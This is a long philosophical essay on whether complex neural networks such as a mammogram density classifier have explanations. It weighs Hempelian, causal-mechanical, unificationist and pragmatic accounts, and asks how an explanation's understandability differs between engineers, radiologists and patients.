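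The original example, by the philosopher Henry Kyburg, is harder for them, and they do not discuss it. Kyburg's law is that all hexed salt dissolves in water. The law is true because all salt dissolves in water, and the deduction that a sample of hexed salt will dissolve depends on it. The argument therefore seems to meet the conditions of the deductive-nomological account, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rejects it as an explanation because the hex has nothing to do with the dissolving. Salmon concluded that irrelevancies are "harmless in arguments but fatal in explanations". If so, adding an irrelevant detail to a deduction can make it fail as an explanation.

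Erasmus and colleagues are too quick to answer that the complexity of an accurate network is not irrelevant in the way a hex is. If a filter yields zero everywhere on a particular mammogram, the weights by which the next layer multiplies those zeros make no difference to the rating, but a full trace still lists them. On Salmon's view, they might spoil the explanation. But an engineer could delete them from the trace, and what remained would be a valid deduction, though probably still far too long for anyone to follow. Large networks would therefore have explanations even on Salmon's stricter view.

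### Is a list of weights a law?

Páez objects to the deduction because he thinks its first premise is not a law. Hempel required laws to be general, and he excluded any statement equivalent to a finite list of particular facts. According to Páez, a description of a trained network is such a list (this weight is 0.3, that one is −1.2, and so on), and it describes a single artefact made for a single purpose.

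He is right about the weights, but the deduction can count them among the particular facts, along with the pixel values. The law would then be that any computer that runs this program properly, with any weights and on any image, outputs the scores that the arithmetic gives. This law is general, but it would be true by definition if "properly" only meant "so that the right scores come out". To avoid that, one would have to say how the machine's circuits add and multiply, and under what conditions they work.

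Such generalisations are narrow and have exceptions, for example when a chip overheats. The same is true of many generalisations in biology. Under Mendel's law of segregation, each of the two versions of a gene has an even chance of ending up in a particular sperm or egg cell, but there are exceptions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, some philosophers call such generalisations laws, while others deny that they are laws but accept that they explain things. On the second view, the deduction about the mammogram would no longer be "nomological", but it could still be an explanation.

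Páez is also right that no deterministic law connects a type of image with the correct decision, but the deduction is about the rating the network gave, whether or not it was correct. If the network rates a fatty breast as dense, premises of the same form explain the mistake. Elsewhere in the chapter, Páez remarks that a trained model does not behave randomly.

### Can anyone know the weights?

Hempel's account also requires the premises to be true. Páez argues that nobody can find out whether a statement of a network's weights is true, because neural networks are not identifiable. A model is identifiable if enough training data would rule out all but one setting of its weights. In a neural network, swapping two nodes in the same layer, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves every output the same, so no amount of data about inputs and outputs could show which arrangement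 produced them. Many different settings may also predict about equally well. Páez infers that the true description of the network exists but is "forever inaccessible to human subjects".

This does not follow for the classifier. Non-identifiability limits what people can infer about the weights from data, but whoever runs the classifier does not need to infer them, because the computer must store the weights to use them. PyTorch's file for the standard ResNet-18 is 44.7 megabytes. With a file like that, an engineer can print any weight, run the program on a mammogram and print what each layer computed. Similarly, nobody can tell from the sum 10 which two numbers a person added, unless the person wrote them down.

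The non-identifiability objection does apply to outsiders. A patient who can only submit images and see the ratings can only guess at the weights. But this opacity comes from secrecy, and the hospital could end it by releasing the weights. Non-identifiability also matters if someone asks why training produced these weights when others would have done as well. The rating of one mammogram, however, depends on the weights the network actually has, regardless of how training arrived at them.

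Páez adds that even someone who could see all the weights would not know how to relate them to features of the image. Erasmus and colleagues agree that such a deduction is extremely hard to understand, which is why they think it needs interpretation. The deduction still works despite Páez's objections, once the weights are moved from the laws to the particular facts.

### Explaining the accuracy instead

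For the inductive-statistical account, Erasmus and colleagues switch from explaining why the network rated one mammogram as dense to explaining why its ratings are so often right. Details of the training procedure serve as statistical laws, and details of the training images as the particular facts. Together they are supposed to make it probable that the outputs are accurate.

They do not state any such law, and Páez complains that it is unclear how details about training could become one. Adam Yala, one of the network's developers, came close to stating one when he told MIT News that radiologists at the hospital largely agree with one another, and that "this high quality dataset enabled us to develop a strong model". His remarks imply that networks trained on consistent ratings usually match new ratings better than networks trained on inconsistent ones. Researchers could test this by training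 the same design on both kinds of ratings.

New information can weaken an explanation of this type. Suppose the clinic buys a new make of X-ray machine whose images look different from those in the training set. Adding this fact to the explanans would make continued high agreement less probable. The indefeasibility thesis therefore holds for this account only if we drop Hempel's requirement of high probability. Even on his view, the new fact would weaken the explanation because of its content, not because it adds complexity, since a different fact might raise the probability.

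Páez's main objection is that a statistical explanation of accuracy does not explain any single prediction. Saying that a reliable network will probably rate a dense breast as dense does not explain how it arrived at the rating, and the people who deployed it already knew it was reliable. He is right. The 77 per cent agreement in the test does not explain any individual match, or any of the roughly 2,000 test images on which the network and the radiologist disagreed.

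He also objects that Hempel designed the model for individual facts, not rates. But Hempel had another model for rates, deductive-statistical explanation, in which one deduces a narrower statistical regularity from a broader statistical law. An explanation of the network's accuracy would fit this model better if someone could state the broader law. For now, the explanation is a sketch that lacks this law, its most important premise, and it explains the classifier's accuracy but none of its ratings.

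### Signals, circuits and causes

The causal-mechanical account explains an event by tracing causal processes to the points where they interact. Erasmus and colleagues illustrate it with noise cancellation, where the processes are two sound waves, one the inverse of the other, and the interaction is the interference that cancels them out. For the classifier, they count inputting the image and the operations of each layer as processes, and the signals between nodes as interactions. This seems backwards, because signals travel as the sound waves do, and nodes are where they meet and change. The explanation should be that signals start from the pixels, meet at the nodes, leave them as new signals and continue until one category has the highest score.

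The new mechanist explanation uses much the same material. Its entities are nodes and layers, and its activities are signalling, input and output. It begins with an image and a network with its weights set, and it ends with a classification. Erasmus and colleagues see no need to describe the circuits underneath as well, unless there are signs that the classification depends on something at that level. They reject the worry that networks are too entangled to divide into parts, because one can list the nodes and say what each does. They also consider an artificial network easier to describe than a biological neuron in one respect, because it has no chemistry to account for. A larger network has more nodes and signals, but one can describe them in the same way.

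According to Páez, all this talk of causes is analogy. A neural network is a mathematical function, and its nodes exchange numbers, which have no physical effects. He accepts that real causal processes occur in the computer's circuits, but he thinks there is no way to match them with the mathematical operations. He also cites the philosopher Juan Durán, who argues that each run of a program uses a different set of physical elements.

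A mathematical function causes nothing, but the network that rated the mammogram was running on a machine in the hospital. This machine intercepts each scan on its way to the radiologist and assigns a rating, which later appears on the radiologist's screen. These are physical events with physical causes. A running program also seems to pass Salmon's test that a causal process can carry a mark. If an engineer alters one stored number halfway through a run, the change will usually spread to the numbers that the machine computes from it, without further interference.

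We can also match the circuits with the mathematics. Engineers design computers so that certain physical states stand for certain numbers, and without such a match nobody could read the rating off the screen. Durán's observation does not rule out a mechanism, since protein synthesis is a standard example of a mechanism even though a cell uses different molecules each time it makes a protein.

Páez has a stronger objection to treating nodes as the entities in a mechanism. He points out that the entities in a new mechanist explanation have a location in space and time, as a ribosome does. In an ordinary computer, a node has no fixed location. The same circuits can compute one node after another, and a "connection" is a weight that the machine fetches from memory. An account of signals passing between nodes correctly describes the calculation, but it does not literally describe things that move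 and collide. A strict causal-mechanical explanation would have to describe the hardware, which Erasmus and colleagues hoped to take for granted.

They could avoid this by adopting another account. The American philosopher James Woodward holds that an explanation shows how an outcome depends on its conditions, so that one can tell what would have happened if they had been different. Páez thinks this account would suit neural networks better, although he also sees problems with it. It is easy to apply to the classifier, since one can change a weight or a pixel, run the program again and see whether the rating changes. This test doesn't require nodes to have a location. Erasmus and colleagues agree that Woodward's account may be useful, but they don't adopt it because he also wants explanations to be "deeper or more satisfying", and they don't want satisfaction to decide whether something is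 explainable. They could accept his what-if test without this preference. The node-level explanation would then count as causal, although no longer in Salmon's sense.

### Whole models

Engineers often want an explanation of a whole model, not just of one of its outputs. Páez points out that the four accounts explain particular events, whereas a trained model is an abstract structure that can take endlessly many inputs, which makes it more like a law of nature. He concludes that the four accounts leave whole models unexplained. To explain them, Erasmus and colleagues would need a theory of how to explain laws. Hempel and Oppenheim admitted they had no such theory, and Páez thinks the situation is no better today.

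This is hard to reconcile with his earlier objection that nothing in a trained model is general enough to be a law. He also reads the accounts too narrowly. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that the deductive-nomological account, in its most general form, covers regularities, such as light obeying the law of refraction, as well as events. Mechanisms also explain regularities. If the classifier tended to rate images from one make of machine as too dense, its weights and the properties of those images could explain this tendency just as they explain a single rating.

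Hempel and Oppenheim had a different problem. They could not say how to tell a real explanation of a law from an empty deduction, such as deducing Kepler's laws of planetary motion from a statement that simply combines them with Boyle's law of gases. This problem is real, but it affects physics as much as machine learning. Páez does not discuss the unificationist account, which explains many phenomena together, because he thinks applying it to networks depends on the deductive-nomological account.

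### The supposed trade-off

If every rating has an explanation, as Erasmus and colleagues use the word, then any trade-off is between accuracy and understanding, not between accuracy and explainability. They describe three common responses to the supposed trade-off with explainability. Some writers would give up accuracy for simpler models, and others want to make complex models more explainable. A third group denies that there is a special problem. Some of them point out that human decision-makers raise similar difficulties, and others, such as Rudin, hold that simpler models are sometimes just as accurate. Erasmus and colleagues reply that all of these responses depend on what "explanation" means.

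Accuracy also depends less on complexity than the trade-off implies. Kaiming He and colleagues trained networks of 18 and 34 layers to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Without shortcut connections, the 34-layer network had a slightly higher error rate than the 18-layer one, at 28.54 per cent against 27.94. With shortcuts, its error rate was lower, at 25.03 per cent against 27.88. The two 34-layer networks had the same number of weights, so the improvement from 28.54 to 25.03 came from better design rather than more weights.

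Erasmus and colleagues conclude that if trust in a medical system only requires explainability, there is no cause for worry. But a network with random weights would also have a complete deduction for every rating, and it would do no better than chance. Explainability in their sense therefore gives a doctor no reason to trust one network more than another. Test results can provide such a reason, and perhaps an explanation that the doctor understands can too.

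### Trivial or false?

Páez presents his overall case as a dilemma. If an explanation is just the set of causes or states that produced an output, whether or not anyone can describe them, then every output has an explanation, and it is trivial to say that networks are explainable. Craver holds a view of this type, and says of such explanations, "They just are." If an explanation is instead a true description that someone can give, then, according to Páez, we cannot always explain a network's output, because nobody can produce such a description for an opaque network.

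Erasmus and colleagues reject Craver's view for much the same reason as Páez. They say it would secure the indefeasibility thesis but make it irrelevant, since people who call for explainable AI want an explanation that someone can give them. By "explanation" they therefore mean a text, and their position depends on whether someone can write a true one. For the density classifier, someone can write a true text consisting of the program, the weights, the pixel values and every step of the calculation. No person will ever read all of it, but a computer can produce and check it.

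Some philosophers would still deny that this text is an explanation, because it does not suit any audience. Erasmus and colleagues answer that these philosophers accept the three-part structure of explanans, process and explanandum and only add conditions to it. The philosophers could therefore adapt the definition of interpretation to their view, although this would complicate the definition.

Páez also takes the indefeasibility thesis to mean that essentially everything is explainable. But the thesis is only about complexity, and there may be other obstacles. If a network's owner had deleted the weights, nobody could write the full text for it, whether the network was small or large.

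Finally, Páez objects that the thesis misrepresents the purpose of explainable AI, since people who ask for it want to understand the system. Erasmus and colleagues agree that most of them want this, and they introduce interpretation to provide it. Páez would rather stop talking about explanation in this context and call the goal "understandable AI".

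## Whether a complex network can have a unifying explanation

Erasmus and colleagues argued that the output of an artificial neural network (ANN) has an explanation under four philosophical accounts, however complex the network is. Prasetya (2022) agrees in *ANNs and Unifying Explanations*, but points out that they left out a fifth influential account, the unificationist one. On this account, to explain things is to derive many different phenomena from a few principles, and complexity does count against an explanation. Adrian Erasmus and Tyler Brunet published a reply the same year.

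### Kitcher's argument patterns

Michael Friedman's idea that science reduces the number of brute facts ran into technical problems. The philosopher Philip Kitcher, in *Explanatory Unification and the Causal Structure of the World* (1989), repaired it by counting patterns of reasoning instead of facts. For Kitcher, an explanation is a derivation, a sequence of statements in which each one is either a premise or follows from earlier ones. Different derivations can share an argument pattern, which has three parts:

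- A schematic argument is a series of schematic sentences, in which dummy letters replace some of the words. "Organisms homozygous for the sickling allele develop sickle-cell anemia" becomes "Organisms homozygous for *A* develop *P*". (An allele is a version of a gene, and a homozygous organism has two copies of the same one.)
- Filling instructions state what may replace each letter. Here, *A* must be the name of an allele and *P* the name of a trait.
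- A classification states which sentences are premises, and which sentences follow from which others and by what rules.

Newtonian mechanics is the standard example. Ducheyne, in *Newton’s Notion and Practice of Unification*, reproduces a pattern that Kitcher had given in 1981 for the motion of a single body. In more familiar letters, it amounts to this:

1. Some force *F* acts on the body *b*.
2. *b* accelerates at some rate *a*.
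3. By Newton's second law, any force equals mass times acceleration.
4. So the mass of *b*, multiplied by *a*, equals *F*.
5. So the position of *b*, *x*, is a certain function of the time, *t*.

The acceleration *a* can also be written d²*x*/d*t*², the rate at which the body's velocity changes. If someone drops a stone of mass *m*, the force on it is *mg*, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. Line 4 becomes *m* d²*x*/d*t*² = *mg*, and the distance fallen is *x* = ½*gt*². If someone pulls a weight on a spring out by a distance *A* and lets go, the force is −*kx*, where *k* is the stiffness of the spring. Line 4 becomes *m* d²*x*/d*t*² = −*kx*, and the solution is *x* = *A* cos(√(*k*/*m*) *t*). The same five lines cover both the falling stone and the bouncing weight, even though they move very differently.

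A set of patterns unifies more if it yields more conclusions, contains fewer patterns, and has more stringent patterns, meaning ones that restrict more tightly what can fill them. Without the demand for stringency, unification would be too easy, because countless arguments with little else in common have the form "if *p* then *q*; *p*; therefore *q*". Newton's pattern is more stringent because it can be filled only with masses, forces, positions and the like. Kitcher gives no formula for weighing the three measures, and admits that in some cases there may be no definite answer.

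He calls the set of derivations that best unifies what scientists believe at a given time the explanatory store. This gives him an answer to the flagpole problem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out. Scientists already explain the size of objects by how the objects came about and what happened to them afterwards. Adding a second pattern that derives sizes from shadows would yield no new conclusions. If it replaced the first pattern, many conclusions would be lost, because many objects cast no suitable shadow. The explanatory store therefore excludes the derivation of the pole's height from its shadow.

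### Prasetya's objection

Prasetya treats one run of the mammogram classifier as an argument. The dummy letters are in the first layer, and the image's pixel values replace them. Since nothing else may replace them, the pattern is stringent. But the argument's premises are the network's millions of weights, and its conclusions are narrow, because the classifier only rates the density of breast tissue. Prasetya concludes that the classifier provides no unifying explanation unless someone can derive all the weights from a smaller set of principles. He thinks the same is true of AI systems in general.

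On the unificationist account, the only kind of complexity that counts against an explanation is a greater variety of premises. A greater variety of conclusions counts in its favour, and difficult mathematics makes no difference. The Schrödinger equation takes more training to follow than Newton's law of gravitation, but this does not make it less explanatory. Unificationists believe in an objective kind of understanding, which comes from organising beliefs efficiently and does not vary from person to person.

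This would be a problem for the definition of interpretation, which starts from an explanation that the user finds hard to understand. If the calculation from the weights is not an explanation, there is no interpretandum. An engineer who found a simpler account of the rating would be explaining it for the first time.

However, Prasetya's argument has a weakness. He set out to ask whether the classifier's output has a unifying explanation, but he assesses whether the classifier itself offers a unified account of its subject. These are different questions. For example, a thermometer measures only temperature, but the laws that explain how it works also explain many other things.

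Prasetya also counts premises, whereas Kitcher counts patterns. In Kitcher's pattern for Mendel's genetics, a single line lists the genotype of every individual in a family tree, however many there are. A single line could list the weights of a network in the same way. The pattern would then specify the network's layout, weights and input, and state that each node computes its output by the usual rule. It would cover every network of this type. Prasetya anticipates something similar and dismisses it as gerrymandering, since anyone can join a million premises with "and". Kitcher bans gerrymandering too, but his target is artificial categories such as "either hexed, or unhexed and made of sodium chloride". The weights belong together because they all have the same role in the calculation, as the genotypes do in Mendel's pattern. Allowing any weights does make the pattern less stringent, but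 Newton's pattern also allows any mass.

The tides, which Prasetya lists among the phenomena that Newton unified, raise the same issue. Ducheyne describes Newton's explanation of a harbour at Batsha, in what is now Vietnam, where the water neither rose nor fell on certain days. Newton supposed that two equal tides reached the harbour by different routes, six hours apart, and cancelled each other out. Because other harbours have different channels, Ducheyne infers that no single argument pattern explains the tides. If he is right, Newtonian mechanics is less unified than Prasetya assumes. But if a general pattern can have gaps that are filled by local facts about each harbour, a network's weights may fill the gaps in a general pattern too.

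### Does a less unifying derivation still explain?

Erasmus and Brunet do not make this argument. They grant that a long description of one network can make a set of patterns less unified, but argue that "unimpressive explanations are still explanations". They read Kitcher as saying that a derivation from a less unifying set still explains, though it advances understanding less. They add that Kitcher regards all explanation as deductive, and that Prasetya has already accepted the indefeasibility thesis for deductive explanations.

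Kitcher's text does not support this reading. To be an acceptable ideal explanation, he writes, a derivation "must belong to the explanatory store", which is the set that unifies best. Erasmus and Brunet report that a derivation is "acceptable" relative to a body of beliefs if it belongs to a set that unifies them. But Kitcher uses "acceptable" relative to a body of beliefs to mean only that every step is valid and every premise is among those beliefs. Sets of derivations must meet this condition before he compares how well they unify.

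The derivation about hexed salt meets it. Kitcher rejects that derivation only because any set that includes it unifies less well than ordinary chemistry, which covers hexed and unhexed salt with one pattern. If less unifying derivations still explained, the hex would explain why the salt dissolves, and the shadow would explain the height of the flagpole. Gijsbers (2011), in *Explanation and determination*, also reads Kitcher's conditions as both necessary and sufficient. Kitcher relaxes the rule slightly. Part of a derivation from the store can answer a question, and so can a new type of derivation that would enter the store once scientists accepted it. But he still excludes derivations that unify less well than those in the store.

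The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a "winner take all" view and considers it a defect. Galileo's law seems to explain how bodies fall even though Newton's theory unifies more. A unificationist could therefore say that explanation comes in degrees, which is how Prasetya presents the account. The first reply would then be much stronger, since a poorly unified derivation could still explain a little. Prasetya would need a threshold below which a derivation explains nothing. He admits that any exact threshold would be arbitrary, but thinks there are clear cases on both sides. The account would also lose its solutions to the problems of the salt and the flagpole.

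A better reply comes from Kitcher himself, who sets no minimum degree of unification. If the world turned out to be messy, the best set of derivations would contain many more patterns, but those derivations would still explain. They would fail to explain only if a rival set unified better. The hexed-salt derivation fails because a rival yields the same conclusion and others too. Nobody has offered a rival to calculating the classifier's exact ratings from its weights.

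Kitcher also forbids people to use a pattern selectively. Anyone who accepts a derivation of the path of Mars must accept a derivation of the path of Venus that has the same pattern. Similarly, anyone who explains the output of a ten-weight network by working through the calculation must accept the same kind of explanation for a network with 11 million weights. If the general pattern for networks belongs in the store, complexity alone would not stop a network's output from being explainable, even on Kitcher's account. Including it seems worthwhile because one more pattern adds a vast number of conclusions, but Kitcher's measures are unweighted, so they cannot be used to prove that it is.

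### Unified theories of AI

In their second reply, which is closer to Kitcher's view, Erasmus and Brunet argue that unification is a property of whole theories, so people should look for it in the science of AI rather than in the explanation of one output. Kitcher likewise holds that nobody can judge the worth of an explanation by considering it alone. Erasmus and Brunet cite gradient descent, shared network designs and methods of interpretation as examples of unification in AI research.

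Gradient descent is the best of the three. It is the usual procedure for training a network, and in its basic form it applies one rule to every weight, again and again:

new weight = old weight − (step size × slope of the error)

The slope measures how much the error would grow if the weight increased slightly, so each step moves the weight in the direction that reduces the error. One can in principle deduce the final weights from the starting weights, the training images in order and the other settings. This is the kind of derivation that Prasetya said was missing, though Erasmus and Brunet do not point this out. The derivation uses few principles, although the particular facts now include more than 40,000 mammograms.

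Shared designs are a weaker example. Engineers can train a ResNet-18 to sort mammograms or photographs of animals, but reusing the design does not explain why the mammogram network rated one breast as dense. The Stanford Encyclopedia makes a similar point about physics, where the same equations can describe orbiting masses and an electric circuit without giving them a common explanation.

Erasmus and Brunet mention methods of interpretation such as approximating a network with a decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of simple questions. Researchers can use this method on many networks, but that does not make the resulting trees explanations in Kitcher's sense. Kitcher allows only accepted premises, and a tree that merely approximates a network raises the same difficulty about truth as any other stand-in. Erasmus and Brunet claim only "a modicum of unification" for these methods.

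### When networks learn a general rule

In *Why Unification Is Conditional in Deep Learning*, a preprint for a 2026 conference, Freeborn objects that both sides treat all networks alike. Some networks learn a patchwork of separate responses to different inputs, while others learn one procedure that covers every case. Freeborn expects patchworks by default, for three reasons. Large networks can memorise even random labels. Training makes small adjustments, which tend to produce local fixes before general rules. Once the network gets its training examples right, ordinary training does little to change it.

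Freeborn's main example is a small network that other researchers trained to add numbers as on a clock face, where 10 + 5 = 3. At first it memorised the sums it was shown and did no better than chance on the rest. Much later in training, it began to get nearly all the rest right too, and by then it used a single procedure for every pair of numbers. Freeborn says this was possible because the training penalised large weights, which favours simpler solutions, and because there was a simple rule to find. Large language models, for which arithmetic is only a small part of the training text, had instead learned what another team called a "bag of heuristics".

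Freeborn calls his proposal "a framework rather than a resolution". It concerns whether what a network has learned is unified, which is a slightly different question from whether people have a unifying explanation of its outputs. The two are connected because, if a network has learned a general procedure, people can derive its answers from a short description of that procedure, without listing every weight. If it has memorised its answers, no such description exists. The density classifier is probably closer to a patchwork, since it learned from the ratings of radiologists, who often disagree, and nobody has found a simple rule behind those ratings.

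### In what sense explainable?

Erasmus and Brunet could have rejected unificationism altogether, since it faces serious objections. Gijsbers argues that it lets every fact explain itself. One can replace any good pattern with "α, therefore α", where only the conclusions of the original pattern may fill α. The new pattern yields the same conclusions and is at least as stringent, so by Kitcher's measures it unifies just as well. Kitcher saw the problem and added a rule to exclude such patterns, but Gijsbers shows that the rule still allows some, such as "α is bigger than the moon, therefore α is bigger than the moon".

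Prasetya anticipates objections of this kind and replies that they do not settle which account to use, because the other four accounts also have well-known problems. He suggests replacing the question "Are AI systems explainable?" with "In what sense are AI systems explainable?" Erasmus and Brunet agree, and say that we should ask the same question about every other phenomenon.

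## One classification and three users: why understanding depends on the person

An engineer, a radiologist and a patient all want to know why the network rated one mammogram as dense. The deduction from its 11 million weights is the same for all three, and none of them can follow it. *Interpretable to Whom?* (2018), by Tomsett and colleagues, recommends asking to whom a system is interpretable, instead of whether it is. Under Erasmus and colleagues' definition, the answer can differ among the three.

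### The engineer, the radiologist and the patient

In *Solving the Black Box Problem*, Zednik (2019) works out what different people need to know about a system. He starts from the philosopher Paul Humphreys, who counts a computing system as opaque to a person if the person does not know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". Zednik takes these to be whatever the person could cite to explain what the system does, such as weights, pieces of hardware or features of the outside world. Opacity is therefore always relative to a person. He borrows a list of roles from Tomsett and colleagues and matches them with four questions: what the system does, why it does it, how it does it, and where in the hardware this happens. His example is a program that estimates loan risk, but the roles also fit a hospital.

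The engineer is what Zednik calls a creator. Engineers know the network's design and can print any weight, but may have no idea what dense tissue looks like on an X-ray. Suppose the classifier has begun to rate too many images from a new machine as dense. To fix this, the engineer asks how the network arrives at the rating. Single weights are of little help because, as Zednik notes, engineers often can't predict whether changing one will alter the system's behaviour completely or hardly at all. A more useful explanation would be that a certain group of nodes responds to a faint haze in the new machine's images, and that switching those nodes off lowers the rating. Zednik describes a similar experiment in which David Bau and colleagues found the nodes responsible for trees in a network that generates pictures of churches, and removed the trees by switching those nodes off.

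The radiologist is an executor, someone who makes decisions with the system's help. Radiologists have seen thousands of mammograms but may never have heard of a filter. The radiologist has to accept or reject the network's rating, and so asks why the network gave it. Zednik thinks that answering a why-question means saying which feature of the world the output depends on. A heat map may show this. One method of making the map works backwards from the output, giving each node a share of the responsibility for the activity in the next layer, until every pixel has a share. The map then highlights the pixels with the largest shares. The radiologist has some reason to accept the rating if these pixels cover the white tissue, but there is a problem if they cover the letters in the corner that mark the image as left or right. Zednik admits that a heat map helps only when the highlighted pixels look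 like something a person can recognise.

The patient, a decision-subject in Zednik's terms, may know nothing about networks or breast density, so a heat map on a grey image would probably mean little to them. A better explanation might say that large parts of the image are white, as they are when a breast contains a lot of glandular and fibrous tissue, and that the program gives such images this rating. But the patient may want to know why their breasts are dense or whether they have cancer, and no explanation of the network, however clear, would answer those questions.

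Zednik thinks that patients and others in their position mostly want to know why, and rarely how. Räz warns against concluding that the inside of the model is irrelevant to them. A patient may not want the weights explained, but the weights may still be part of what explains the rating. Suppose another hospital's program rated the same patient's tissue as scattered a month earlier. The two programs may disagree because the radiologists who labelled one program's training images were quicker to call tissue dense. The patient would learn this only from an explanation that covers how each program was developed.

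### What an explanation cannot supply

Erasmus and colleagues argue for user-relativity on the grounds that understanding a phenomenon requires both an explanation of it and something else, which depends partly on the person. For de Regt, this second requirement is a theory that the scientist finds intelligible.

Strevens (2013), in *No Understanding without Explanation*, holds that understanding requires grasping an explanation, not just knowing that it is correct. In his example, which assumes for simplicity that Newton's theory is true, someone knows Newton's laws and has heard from a reliable source that they entail Kepler's laws of planetary motion. This person knows a correct explanation of Kepler's laws and knows that it is correct. Strevens concludes that they still don't understand Kepler's laws, because they cannot see how Newton's laws lead to them. By this standard, the engineer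 who has only the full calculation doesn't understand the mammogram's rating any more than the patient does. The engineer knows that the weights and pixel values entail the rating, because the computer derived it from them, but doesn't see how.

Kareem Khalifa, who compares grasping to scientific knowledge, is more lenient. In *The Role of Explanation in Understanding*, he says that students who have memorized a correct explanation have some understanding, and that they gain more as they learn further details and better explanations. On his view, the engineer understands the rating slightly.

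On all three views, two people can have the same explanation and differ in how well they understand it. Erasmus and colleagues add an argument from translation, which changes the words but keeps the structure. "The tissue is dense" and "Das Gewebe ist dicht" have the same meaning, but a patient who speaks only English understands only the first. If someone translated a whole explanation into German, its premises would still be true and its steps still valid, so it would still be an explanation, but the English speaker would no longer understand it. Interpretation can therefore work without adding information, because a person who cannot understand one version of an explanation may understand another with exactly the same structure.

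So an explanation can exist even if a user does not understand it.

Some philosophers say that whatever fails to produce understanding is not an explanation. They can accept Erasmus and colleagues' first premise, that understanding requires an explanation, and add that an explanation requires understanding. The first premise therefore doesn't count against them, although Erasmus and colleagues think it does. These philosophers would have to reject the second premise, that understanding takes something beyond the explanation. The translation example is a better argument against them, since it would be odd to say that a German textbook doesn't explain anything when its reader knows only English.

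### Pragmatic accounts of explanation

Philosophers call an account of explanation pragmatic if it makes explanation depend on the people who ask for it or receive it. Bas van Fraassen's is the best known. Räz illustrates one part of it with the question "Why did Adam eat the apple?" With the stress on "Adam", a good answer might be that nobody else was there. With the stress on "apple", it might be that there was also pie, but Adam was on a diet. The mammogram question is ambiguous in the same way. Explaining why the network chose "dense" over "heterogeneous", the adjacent category on the scale, may involve only a small patch of the image, while explaining why it chose "dense" over "fatty" probably involves most of it.

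Even once the contrast is clear, though, a correct answer can be too hard for the questioner to follow. This part of van Fraassen's account therefore keeps the distinction between explanation and understanding. Peter Achinstein's account also keeps it. In the 1980s he analysed explaining as something a speaker does to make a thing understandable to an audience, which a speaker can try to do and fail.

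The distinction disappears only if an explanation must be something people can grasp. Räz holds a moderate version of this view. He writes that one could in principle cite the entire history of a model's output, including all the training data, but that this would not be an explanation because it is too large to grasp. He thinks an explanation must have a basis in fact and be graspable, at least in principle and with training or guidance. On this view, the full calculation of the mammogram's rating is not an explanation, and an engineer who produces a good heat map is explaining the rating for the first time, not interpreting an earlier explanation. Zhong also treats explanations as partly the product of their recipients' beliefs and background knowledge.

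Erasmus and colleagues reply that people can choose whichever type of explanation suits their purpose without making purposes part of what an explanation is. They also think that keeping "explanation" and "understanding" separate helps to locate the problem, and on this point their argument is stronger. If "explanation" implied understanding, the complaint that a rating has no explanation could mean either that its weights are secret or that they are baffling, and these problems need different remedies.

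### Understanding without an explanation

The philosopher Peter Lipton (not Zachary Lipton) disputed the first premise in a 2009 essay. He argued that understanding something means having the kinds of knowledge that explanations provide, and that people can sometimes get this knowledge in other ways. One of his examples is an orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system. Someone who plays with it may understand why planets sometimes appear to move backwards across the sky but be unable to put this into words. Lipton thought that knowledge counts as an explanation only if the person can make it explicit.

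Another example is Galileo's argument that heavy objects do not fall faster than light ones. If they did, a light stone tied to a heavy one should slow it down, but the two stones together are heavier and should fall faster than the heavy one alone. The contradiction seems to show why weight makes no difference, without any physical explanation.

Strevens replies that the person with the orrery does grasp an explanation but is poorly suited to expressing it. Galileo's argument relies on the intuition that tying a rope around two stones does not affect how they fall. If this intuition is part of the correct physical explanation, then people who follow the argument have grasped part of that explanation. If it isn't, they only feel that they understand. Khalifa concedes more to Lipton by accepting that there can be understanding without explanation, but he argues that in each of Lipton's cases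 some correct explanation would provide more understanding.

Similarly, after a year with the classifier, a radiologist may have a good sense of which images it will rate as dense but be unable to explain why. Stuart, in *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding, Applied to the Case of AI-Assisted Science*, would probably count this as practical understanding, which consists of learned skills. One of his examples is an expert who can see tumours in X-rays, perhaps without being able to describe a method. Stuart also distinguishes objectual understanding, a grasp of how the parts of a whole subject fit together. An engineer may understand the network's design in this sense but not why it gave a particular rating.

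If these cases count, the first premise is false of understanding in general. It may still be true of understanding why something happened, which is all that Strevens claims, and all three users began with a why-question. The definition also doesn't imply that interpretation is the only way to gain understanding. But if a hospital found that its radiologists learned more about the classifier from a year of practice than from any heat map, it would have less reason to ask for interpretations.

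### Understanding as something people can do

Grasping is hard to observe, and people can feel that they understand when they don't. Strevens mentions creationists who believe that a great flood carved the Grand Canyon in about a year. They may follow their own explanation perfectly, but it is wrong, so they don't understand how the canyon formed.

The what-if test that Páez takes from Kuorikoski and Ylikoski is easier to apply, because it treats understanding as an ability. Ylikoski calls understanding "a behavioral concept". We judge it by how well people perform, whatever goes on in their heads. An experimenter could show the radiologist a set of altered mammograms, with a white patch darkened or a corner label removed, and ask how the network would rate each one. Running the network on the same images would give the right answers. Since the definition requires only that the new explanation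 be more understandable than the old one, the experimenter could compare the score of a user *u* with the original explanation, E, and with the new one, E′:

score(*u*, E′) > score(*u*, E)

Researchers have run tests of roughly this kind on heat maps. In one study that Páez cites, the maps did very little to help people predict a network's output for new images.

The test needs to rule out exact calculation, as De Regt's criterion does. Otherwise, an engineer with a computer could answer every question correctly by running the program, even with the original 11 million weights. The questions should also suit the user. An engineer should be able to say what will happen if someone switches off a group of nodes, but nobody needs to ask a patient that.

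Strevens objects to including such abilities in the definition of understanding. Many people understand the tides but could not construct an explanation of them from the theory of gravity. He considers this ability strong evidence of understanding, but not a requirement for it. Experimenters need only evidence, though, and his example concerns constructing explanations, which is much harder than answering what-if questions.

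### The worry about objectivity

Räz sees a danger in tying explanation too closely to its audience. If an explanation succeeds only when people grasp it, and grasping varies between individuals, then whether something is an explanation could depend on the mood of the person who asked. *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations* (2025) describes an extreme approach of this kind, which holds that explanations exist only in observers' minds and that researchers construct them to fit users' expectations. Räz points out that in science the community, not each individual, decides what is graspable. The community can be wrong, but its judgment is still less subjective than one person's.

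Erasmus and colleagues avoid the extreme because only understandability varies with the user in their definition. The weights and pixel values either entail the rating or they don't, regardless of who is looking. Whether a particular radiologist can follow a particular explanation depends on the radiologist, but it is still a matter of fact, just as it is a fact whether a shoe fits a particular foot. Zednik simplifies the matter by considering roles rather than individuals. A hospital can more easily cater to radiologists as a group than to each one on its staff, although an explanation that suits most of them will not suit all.

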